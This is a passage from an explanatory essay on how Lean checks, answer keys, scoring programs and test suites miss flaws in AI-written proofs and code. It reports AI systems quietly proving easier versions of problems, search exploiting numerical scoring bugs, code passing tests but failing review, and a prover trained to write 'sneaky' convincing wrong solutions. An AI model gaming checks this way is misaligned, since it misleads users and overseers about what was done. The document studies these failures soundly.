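| The translation used a wrong quantifier or connective, or dropped a hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| The translator overlooked how Lean represents numbers or operations | 103 (35%) |
| The source relied on a convention it didn't state | 23 (8%) |
| The problem had changed through repetition in the literature | 15 (5%) |
| Lean parsed the expression differently, for example because of misplaced brackets | 9 (3%) |
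| The source itself contained a mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

These are only the errors that somebody caught, so they don't give an error rate. An audit of 100 statements from the collection comes closer to one. It found 14 that did not match their informal source, a count that *Formal Conjectures* treats as a lower bound. Seven of them shifted the meaning slightly but were at least as hard as the original, four were unprovable as written, and three weakened the claim. Only those three could lead to a proof that wrongly looks like a success. Still, the project requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, so a statement that a model translates without review has less protection against these errors.

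Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt to prove the main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, discusses them in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. Of 290 results with Lean code, the code for around 38 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees a Lean file attached to a paper could easily assume that it does.

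### Models that change the problem

A problem can also change without being translated into Lean. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents plan, write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. While building it, the researchers found that models sometimes altered the problem by changing a quantifier, strengthening an assumption, weakening the conclusion, restricting the domain, or proving a special case and presenting it as the whole theorem. The proofs could be correct, "but for the wrong problem." The researchers call this problem modification and class it as a form of reward hacking, since the model produces what the verifier accepts and not what the user asked for.

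The remedy is to give the verifying agent the original problem and the finished proof, without the prover's working, and have it compare the two statements word by word before checking any mathematics. In one configuration, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but with so few acceptances, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16% at the 95% confidence level.

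A fixed formal statement prevents this trick, because if the prover changes a quantifier, its proof no longer matches the target and fails the check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system for formalising research papers that works this way, with the target statements given in a separate file. The paper also cites a DeepMind sweep through Paul Erdős's problems, in which graders found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct", and says that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. It closes only part of the gap, because Lean would reject the solutions with broken arguments but accept a valid proof of a trivial reading. Someone also still has to write the target file.

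### Erdős problems solved in an easier reading

Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Many are only a sentence or two long and easy to formalise, so people often try to solve them with AI. Several have turned out to have an easy reading as well as a hard one.

Problem 124 is about whether every large enough integer can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power of each base at most once. The bases $d$ must all be at least 3, and the fractions $1/(d-1)$ must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, for example, since $1/2+1/3+1/6=1$. In the easier version, the powers start at $d^0=1$, so 1 can be used once for each base. In the harder version, the powers start at $d^k$ for a chosen $k\geq1$, and the bases must have no factor greater than 1 common to all of them.

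On November 30, Nguyễn (2025) began a thread in the Lean community's chat, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, with the news that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. Buzzard replied within the hour that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then confirmed that the proof was correct and that it answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. But Aristotle had solved the easier version of the problem, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

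The easier version has a proof of a few lines. List all the allowed powers in increasing order. If each number in the list is at most one more than the sum of those before it, then sums of listed numbers leave no gaps. Now let $a$ be the next number in the list. For each base $d$, the powers already listed run from 1 up to the one before some $d^e\geq a$, so they add up to

$$\frac{d^e-1}{d-1}\;\geq\;\frac{a-1}{d-1}.$$

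The fractions $1/(d-1)$ add up to at least 1, so summing over the bases gives at least $a-1$, which is exactly what the condition requires. If the powers start at $d^k$ instead, the numerator becomes $d^e-d^k$, the guaranteed total falls short by a fixed amount, and the argument fails.

Bloom judged the solved version to be about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. The easier one comes from two fairly obscure collections that Erdős published alone in 1997, where he may have miswritten the problem, though Bloom called this pure speculation. The Lean statement also contained what *Formal Conjectures* describes as an unintended extra hypothesis, but this didn't affect the result because Aristotle's proof never used it.

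It would be harsh to call this a misformalisation because, apart from the unused hypothesis, the formal statement matched something Erdős wrote. But someone who reads that an AI has settled a 30-year-old Erdős problem would probably think of the version that four mathematicians posed in a paper, which the proof did not address.

Problem 728 turned out better, because the first proof helped lead to a solution of the intended problem. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it settled one version of the problem, but the website's wording was vague and nobody was sure this was the intended version. Forum participants worked out which version was intended, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended. The intended problem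 was soon solved too.

Failed attempts can improve a question as well. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ takes infinitely many values not divisible by the $(k-2)$-th power of any prime. Attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed more conditions, including that $k$ is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and the website now includes them. Joseph Myers made the general point in the thread on problem 124 that a literal statement may be much easier than its author intended, and that one can often reword it to remove the easy argument and keep the idea.

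### Four questions, and the Riemann hypothesis

Buzzard's post on Xena lists four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final decision?

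Eight days after the post appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's questions one by one and certified the statement and the proof as correct.

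Checking that the formal statement matched the informal one was the easiest part, because the formal statement already existed. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, and takes about two lines. In words, every complex number $s$ at which the zeta function is zero has real part $1/2$, unless $s$ is 1 or of the form $-2(n+1)$ for a natural number $n$. A reader can compare every clause with a textbook. The formula uses $n+1$ because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the textbook's "trivial" zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean has to assign it one anyway.

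The statement still depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function being correct. Loeffler and Stoll had described that definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped it to fit the proof. They had also formalised a good deal of theory around it, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. If the definitions had been badly wrong, some of those proofs would probably have failed.

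Compiling code on this scale is not trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the work until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged all 175,187 modules compiling without errors.

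Checking that the code proves the right statement is a separate step, because code can redefine familiar names and symbols, so a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" might be about something else. The community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement. Sutherland also checked that the Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, since an extra axiom could have assumed the conclusion.

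The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, and that people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner had also just built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche, Lean's own kernel and several other checkers all accepted the Riemann proof.

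### Why some statements are much harder to audit

The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case because its statement is short and famous, and every concept in it was already in a library that experts had carefully reviewed. Many important theorems lack this advantage. According to Xena, a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which doesn't yet have the necessary concepts. A reviewer has to check all of those definitions before knowing what the final line means.

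The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October 2026, is another example. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including the 26 exceptional cases called the sporadic groups. Most of these are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and he thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

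This is evidence, but it is stronger against some errors than others. The theorem's main claim is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition of one sporadic group left the true group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would accept no proof. But if a definition were so loose that one entry covered more groups than it should, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof is little evidence against that kind of error.

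Contributors to Formal Conjectures try to catch both sorts of error by proving small facts about each new definition, for example that the even numbers have density one half. These facts make up more than a third of the collection. A definition that is too loose will fail a test of what it should exclude, but only if someone has written that test.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

Buzzard's questions do not cover whether the Lean proof follows the argument in the accompanying paper. The Riemann proof came without a written argument, so the issue did not arise there. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that when a result comes as a paper plus Lean code, the two can differ.

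One of their small examples is the claim that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\geq-1$. The claim is true, but they wrote a wrong proof of it that factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the written proof was right.

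Their main case is OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. There is no problem with the formal statement of the theorem, which OpenAI took from the Formal Conjectures collection, changing only technical details such as names and notation. But some intermediate steps in the Lean code differ from those in the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$ and is therefore weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different method.

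Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has not shown the written proof to be right, though they don't say it is wrong. In this kind of autoformalisation, the AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. No step in this process compares the code with the written argument. If that argument has a mistake that can't be repaired, the AI can succeed only by finding a different argument.

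They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That rules out a program that handles every text, but people can still compare one lemma with one Lean theorem. For both Navier–Stokes mismatches, they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the relevant passage, and it described the discrepancy in under four minutes.

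Silent repairs are often welcome. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT wrote the first proof and Aristotle formalised it in Lean. The authors noticed only afterwards that a function in ChatGPT's draft lacked a property the proof needed. This confused them, because the formal proof was already finished, so they translated the Lean back into ordinary language. They found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked, and they used the replacement in their paper. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar repair to the system's own informal reasoning on an olympiad problem.

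Such a repair doesn't affect a user who needs only the theorem, but a user who wants to cite a lemma from the paper or learn the method needs to know where the two versions differ. *The exponent $3/4$ for the exceptional sets of the equations $K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z$* (2026), on a generalisation of the Erdős–Straus problem, is unusually helpful. Its formal proof is 25,504 lines long, but a separate 122-line file restates the main theorems for auditing. The formal count requires positive integers and uses rational arithmetic, which avoids the division pitfalls described above. An appendix lists places where the formal proof differs from the text, such as a step that uses a smaller range of values than the written version.

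## Checks that cover only part of the task

With a proof assistant, most of the risk is in the statement to be proved. Answer keys, scoring programs and test suites cover much less of an output, and researchers have measured some of what each one misses.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If you join every pair of five points on a circle with a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside it, the lines divide the disc into 16 regions. A model could reach this answer by counting the regions for one to four points, which gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, and guessing that the number doubles each time. The doubling rule is false, since six points give 31 regions, not 32. But the answer of 16 would still get full marks when checked against an answer key, and RLVR makes this kind of guess more likely.

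Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct final answer is not reliable evidence of correct reasoning. Training language models on final answers raised their scores from poor to near-perfect in about a year on contests such as the American AIME, which mark only the answer. The resulting models still often wrote invalid proofs and judged flawed proofs to be valid. An answer key also can't be used to grade proof problems, because they have no final answer to compare.

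Training may even encourage bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that a guess with invented reasoning can earn the same reward as a careful derivation, usually with less work.

DeepSeek replaced the answer key with a second model, called a verifier, that reads the whole proof. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. The verifier received a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the mathematician's score and $s'$ was the verifier's.

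This reward turned out to have the same weakness as the answer key. If a mathematician gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave it 0 earned full marks, even if the errors it listed did not exist. The researchers therefore trained the model to do a further job, which they call meta-verification: checking whether the listed errors are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Score accuracy alone would therefore have given no sign of the improvement, or of the problem. (The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what its rater rewards.)

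The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Provided the output is in the right format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $m$ is a rating of the self-assessment between 0 and 1. Suppose the proof is fatally flawed, so $s=0$. If the writer presents it as perfect, $s'=1$ and the reward is 0. If the writer admits the flaw and describes it accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. With an answer key, by contrast, a confident bluff costs nothing.

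The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to mathematicians who marked its best proofs. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation, because for each problem the system began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each one, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. AI systems have since proved far harder theorems, including the Navier–Stokes result described earlier, so the invalid proofs of earlier models are not a good guide to what the best models can do now. The limitation of the answer key remains, however, because it comes from the key and not from the model.

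By changing the reward, DeepSeek gained a checker that covers the reasoning but gave up some protection against reward hacking. In 2024 it recommended rule-based checks wherever possible because they are hard to fool. For proofs, it went back to a learned judge because no simple rule can check a proof written in ordinary prose. In the last two rounds of training, models supplied all the labels for new proofs, although quality checks showed that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

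### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can also reject correct work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right.

At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. The organisers consulted the experts who had contributed them and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answer to each of these problems turned out to be right.

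In an evaluation, a wrong answer key makes a model look worse than it is, and in training it would penalise the model for correct physics. The problem also grows as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 problems out of 100, and that a model never makes the same mistake as the key. A model that is right half the time will disagree with the key on about 53 problems and be right on only 3 of those. A model that is right 98% of the time will disagree on about 8 and be right on about 6 of them. A developer can therefore safely assume that a mismatch is the weaker model's fault, but the same assumption about the stronger model would usually be wrong.

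The physicists also had to account for the many ways of writing the same formula. They added specific values to the questions so that each answer became a number or a short list of numbers, because asking a language model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent would have added another source of error. One problem asks for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The original answer was a formula. The revised question gives the axion's speed, the refractive index and several other quantities, and asks for the rate at two different masses.

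This made lucky guesses very unlikely and caught some serious mistakes. On a problem set in four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker models got the wrong number because they used formulas from a related paper that hold only in five dimensions. But there were also new ambiguities. After the final runs, the organisers discovered that two questions didn't fully specify their conventions, and they widened the answer key to allow the choices the models had made. The one problem that Astra failed, which no other model solved either, also depends on a somewhat loose reading of its wording. The grading used only the final numbers, so a score of 49 out of 50 is little evidence of how clearly or rigorously Astra derived them.

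### How a search finds the holes in a scoring program

Some problems have no single right answer, only better and worse ones, so the checker returns a score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems, most of them of this kind.

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, a scoring program runs each new version and grades its output, and the high scorers are the starting point for the next round. In the setting the researchers used most, each program is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to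 millions of trials that each take little compute, all aimed at raising the score.

One of the paper's examples is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or four-link loops. The score is the number of links, minus a penalty for every triangle or four-link loop. Suppose someone carelessly sets the penalty at half a point. A new link that creates one triangle then still raises the score by half a point, so the search keeps it. The search will fill the network with triangles and report an excellent score for a network that breaks the rules.

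The first problem the researchers tried went wrong in a less obvious way. It concerns the smallest constant $C$ for which

$$\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx\;\le\;C\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2$$

holds for every function $f$ whose total area is finite. Dividing the left side by the squared integral on the right gives a score for any particular $f$, and a high score shows that $C$ must be at least that large. Earlier work had proved that $C$ lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so a score above 0.411 has to be an error. AlphaEvolve could propose any function it liked, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. In every run, it eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

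This could happen, for example, if the program estimates the area under a curve by measuring its height at regular points, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function $\sin^2(100\pi x)$ is zero at all of those points, so the estimated area is 0, although the true area is ½. The score above divides by the square of an area, so a function whose area the program badly underestimates can get an enormous score. No ordinary function would do this by accident, but a search that tries huge numbers of functions and keeps the top scorers will tend to find one that does.

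Georgiev and colleagues suggest fixing this by allowing only step functions, which stay constant on intervals of a fixed, equal width. The area under a step function is a plain sum, so a program can compute it exactly. The integral of $f(x)f(x+t)$ changes linearly with $t$ between multiples of the step width, so a program can find the exact minimum by checking those multiples. The researchers did not rerun this problem, but the same restriction worked on several similar ones. In one of these, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound on a constant from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

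The paper reports a general "cheating phenomenon" and names other causes, such as testing a condition like "this function is never negative" at only finitely many points, or relying on cheap language models that sometimes give wrong answers. Rounding is also a risk. For a problem about where certain functions last change sign, the researchers compared a fast scorer that used ordinary rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they needed extended precision and exact fractions.

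A compromise is to search with a quick check and apply a stricter one to the best result. AlphaEvolve used this approach to show that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. During the search, the scorer added up how much the spheres overlapped. Once the total fell below about $10^{-20}$, it was possible to prove that the near miss could be turned into an exact arrangement. A strict final check prevents a false result from being reported, but it doesn't guide the search, so a search that spends a week exploiting a flaw in the quick check will end without a valid result.

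A surprising score can also mean that the researchers were wrong. One problem asked which constants make a certain inequality true for every polynomial whose roots add up to zero. For polynomials of degree 5, the researchers expected one of the constants to be 0.6. AlphaEvolve was supposed to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out everything smaller, but it could rule out only values below about 0.543. The researchers had forgotten the condition that the roots add up to zero, so their error looked like a weak search. Their extreme case needed five nonzero real numbers of equal size, some positive and some negative, and five such numbers can't add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the corrected bound.

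### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would not accept

Software has the largest body of evidence, because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide whether a change is good enough. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer merges it into the project or asks for improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared this kind of judgement with the results of automatic tests.

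In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then read one pull request for each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

| Problem found in review | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
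|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is wordy or hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Pull requests that passed the tests had these problems about as often as those that failed, except for problems with the core function, which the tests were meant to check. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring one of the four passing pull requests up to standard, about a third of the time it took to do a typical task from scratch. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. None of the four was acceptable, but with such a small sample, the true acceptance rate for passing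 code could still be as high as about 53% at the 95% confidence level.

In a much larger follow-up study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, covering 95 of the issues, without being told who or what had written each one. The main analysis used the pull requests that had passed the benchmark's tests.

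Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The models' merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to be too harsh on AI code as on human code, which seems reasonable but is hard to verify.

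The opposite error, rejecting a valid solution, was rare. METR had maintainers look at a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of those issues. This fits the observation in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* that failing a test is much more informative than passing one.

Maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests for three main reasons: it was of poor quality or ignored the project's conventions, it broke something else, or it did not solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed without fixing the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code.

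The gap looks even larger when measured by task length. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on issues that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on issues that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the length of task the model can handle, but less confident about the exact numbers, because most issues in the benchmark take similar amounts of time.

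METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, while a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figures may not hold for the much stronger models available now.

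The gap between test scores and merge rates may grow as models improve, which would resemble the earlier example of the 1,000 routes, but the evidence is weak. In METR's data, test scores rose faster than merge rates by about 10 percentage points a year. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

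Neither study shows that RLVR causes the gap. METR suspected in 2025 that training on automatic scores would make models relatively better at tasks that can be scored automatically. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar models trained with and without such rewards.

The tests themselves are sometimes at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, and experienced engineers marked 249. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some task descriptions omit requirements or mislead the model. Other tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this last problem as the main fault for 9.4% of tasks, compared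 with only 4.1% for the agents.

The best models now pass 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes presumably came from tests that cover too little. But the agents attributed only about 30 broken tasks to that problem, so in other cases the model must have met a requirement that the task did not state properly, either by guessing well or because it had seen the original code in training.

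OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro. It had already given up on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study, because of flaws in its design and because models may have seen the solutions. Epoch AI, a research group, is less worried about the quality of those tasks and estimates that 5% to 10% of them contain errors. If that is right, broken tasks can explain only a small part of the gap METR found.

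### Repairing a check and completing a requirement

The four pull requests that passed the tests in METR's 2025 study had two kinds of problems. In one, the core function was wrong, and a better test would have caught the mistake. In the other three, the code did what the tests were meant to confirm but lacked other things the project required, such as documentation or tests of its own. More thorough tests of the core function would not have caught these omissions.

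People can usually repair a faulty check once they know what result it should have given. The physicists corrected their solutions, and Georgiev and colleagues could replace estimated integrals with exact sums. OpenAI's audit suggests that such repairs are getting easier, because AI agents can now read tasks, tests and attempted solutions on a scale that used to be impractical.

If a check is sound but the requirement is incomplete, fixing the checker won't help. For five points on a circle, 16 is the correct answer, so checking the answer can't reveal whether it came from the doubling rule. A developer who wants valid reasoning has to ask for something else, such as a proof, or at least the answer for six points, where that rule fails. The same problem arises when a proof assistant checks a proof of a formal statement that doesn't express what was intended, or when a computer model correctly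 predicts one property of a drug molecule but the chemist also needs to be able to make the molecule.

Georgiev and colleagues met a mild case of this when they looked for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about networks. Constant functions always make the two sides of the inequality exactly equal, so they come as close to a counterexample as possible without being one. The scorer was right to rate them highly, but everyone already knew about them. The researchers added a penalty for functions that were close to constant, which changed what they were asking for. (They still didn't find a counterexample.)

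Some missing requirements, such as formatting, are easy to add because programs can check them automatically. METR notes that many of the failures it saw might each be simple to fix. Other requirements need a new kind of checker, which makes its own errors, as DeepSeek found when it wanted to reward reasoning. Whether a check is adequate also depends on its purpose. A test suite that ignores documentation is a sound test of whether code works but an inadequate test of whether to merge it.

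There may also be requirements that nobody knows how to write down. Chandra and colleagues do not think a near-perfect score makes an agent a good physicist, because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a research project, after someone has chosen a theory and found an interesting question to ask about it. In their experience, agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on details that people find dull, though they offer this only as an impression. They also say that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for research students. Astra can now solve such a problem for less than three dollars on average, but that is little help if the supervisor wanted the student to learn how to solve it.

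## Why answers trained for correctness can be hard to read

Answer keys, test suites and proof assistants don't measure legibility, which is how easily a person can follow and check an output. If the checker accepts both, a solution that states its plan, explains the hard step carefully and skips the routine ones earns the same reward as one that does the opposite. Training therefore gives a model no incentive to order its steps well, cut unnecessary ones or explain why it takes them.

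This alone wouldn't make the writing worse. If training makes every accepted solution more likely by the same factor, as in the 1,000-route example, the proportion that is readable stays the same. Legibility falls when a less readable way of working passes more often than a more readable one, as strategy B does in the two-strategy example.

A model can raise its accuracy by solving a problem more than once in the same answer. Suppose it gets a certain kind of problem right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. If it solves the problem three times and reports the result that comes up at least twice, it will be right about 90% of the time. The reader has three times as much to read, but only the gain in accuracy affects the reward.

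Very small steps can also help a model pass. Suppose an argument has three parts, and a model gets each part right once in ten attempts. The model needs about 1,000 attempts on average if a checker can judge only the whole argument, but about 30 if the checker can confirm each part separately. A search for proofs therefore does better when it breaks an argument into pieces small enough to check, and passing doesn't require putting the pieces back together in a way that shows the overall plan.

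Some measurements of finished proofs fit this account. A lemma proved once and used ten times saves nine repetitions. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, estimated how much formal proofs save in this way by comparing each proof with a version without such shortcuts. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the available saving, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55% and 86%. But Mathlib is a carefully reviewed library, so this partly compares first drafts with edited work.

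*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) also found that AI proofs cite results from further back, at an average distance of 111.2 compared with 86.3 for human proofs. The paper suggests this may be why readers find AI proofs less intuitive. Like Aryal's figures, these come from the proofs themselves and not from observing people read them.

A long search can still produce a short proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called Pharos that spent about 20 hours looking for a new proof of a known result in algebraic geometry. It verified 273 facts, and the final proof uses four of them. Human authors routinely do this kind of pruning. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) suggests that critics might have found OpenAI's 722 papers hard to follow because human papers, by comparison, often present a more refined version of the original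 reasoning.

Length also matters less to someone who only wants to know what has been proved. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined an OpenAI release that keeps theorem statements and proofs in separate files. The statements made up 0.263% of the Lean code. A reader who wants to know why the theorems are true still has to work through the rest.

### OpenAI's experiment with grade-school mathematics

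In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured how training for correctness affects human readers. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known answers. The starting model had already had some training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs.

They first trained this model with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right, plus a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

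To measure the effect, the researchers hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, taking at most 45 seconds per solution. The judges saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and from two later points in training. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model had written them. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check would be most useful.

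Some of the decline may be due to length, since 45 seconds is not long to read a solution that works everything out several times. The test also measures only whether people can spot errors quickly, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as one of many possible measures of legibility. It provides little evidence about whether a mathematician with a week to study a proof could learn something from it.

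The researchers then tried to train for legibility as well, using a second, much smaller model as a stand-in for the human reader. The large model is called the prover and the small one the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in its initial training. Training alternated between the two:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the starting model and from provers trained in earlier rounds.
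2. The prover then learned to convince that verifier. Half the time its prompt told it to be helpful, and the reward favoured correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. The other half of the time its prompt told it to be "sneaky", and the reward favoured convincing solutions with wrong answers.

The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's next round of training, so that it had to learn to catch them. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem. The reward in the helpful role was

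$$R=\begin{cases} v & \text{if } v>0 \text{ and the answer is correct,}\\ -v & \text{if } v>0 \text{ and the answer is wrong,}\\ -1 & \text{if } v\le 0.\end{cases}$$

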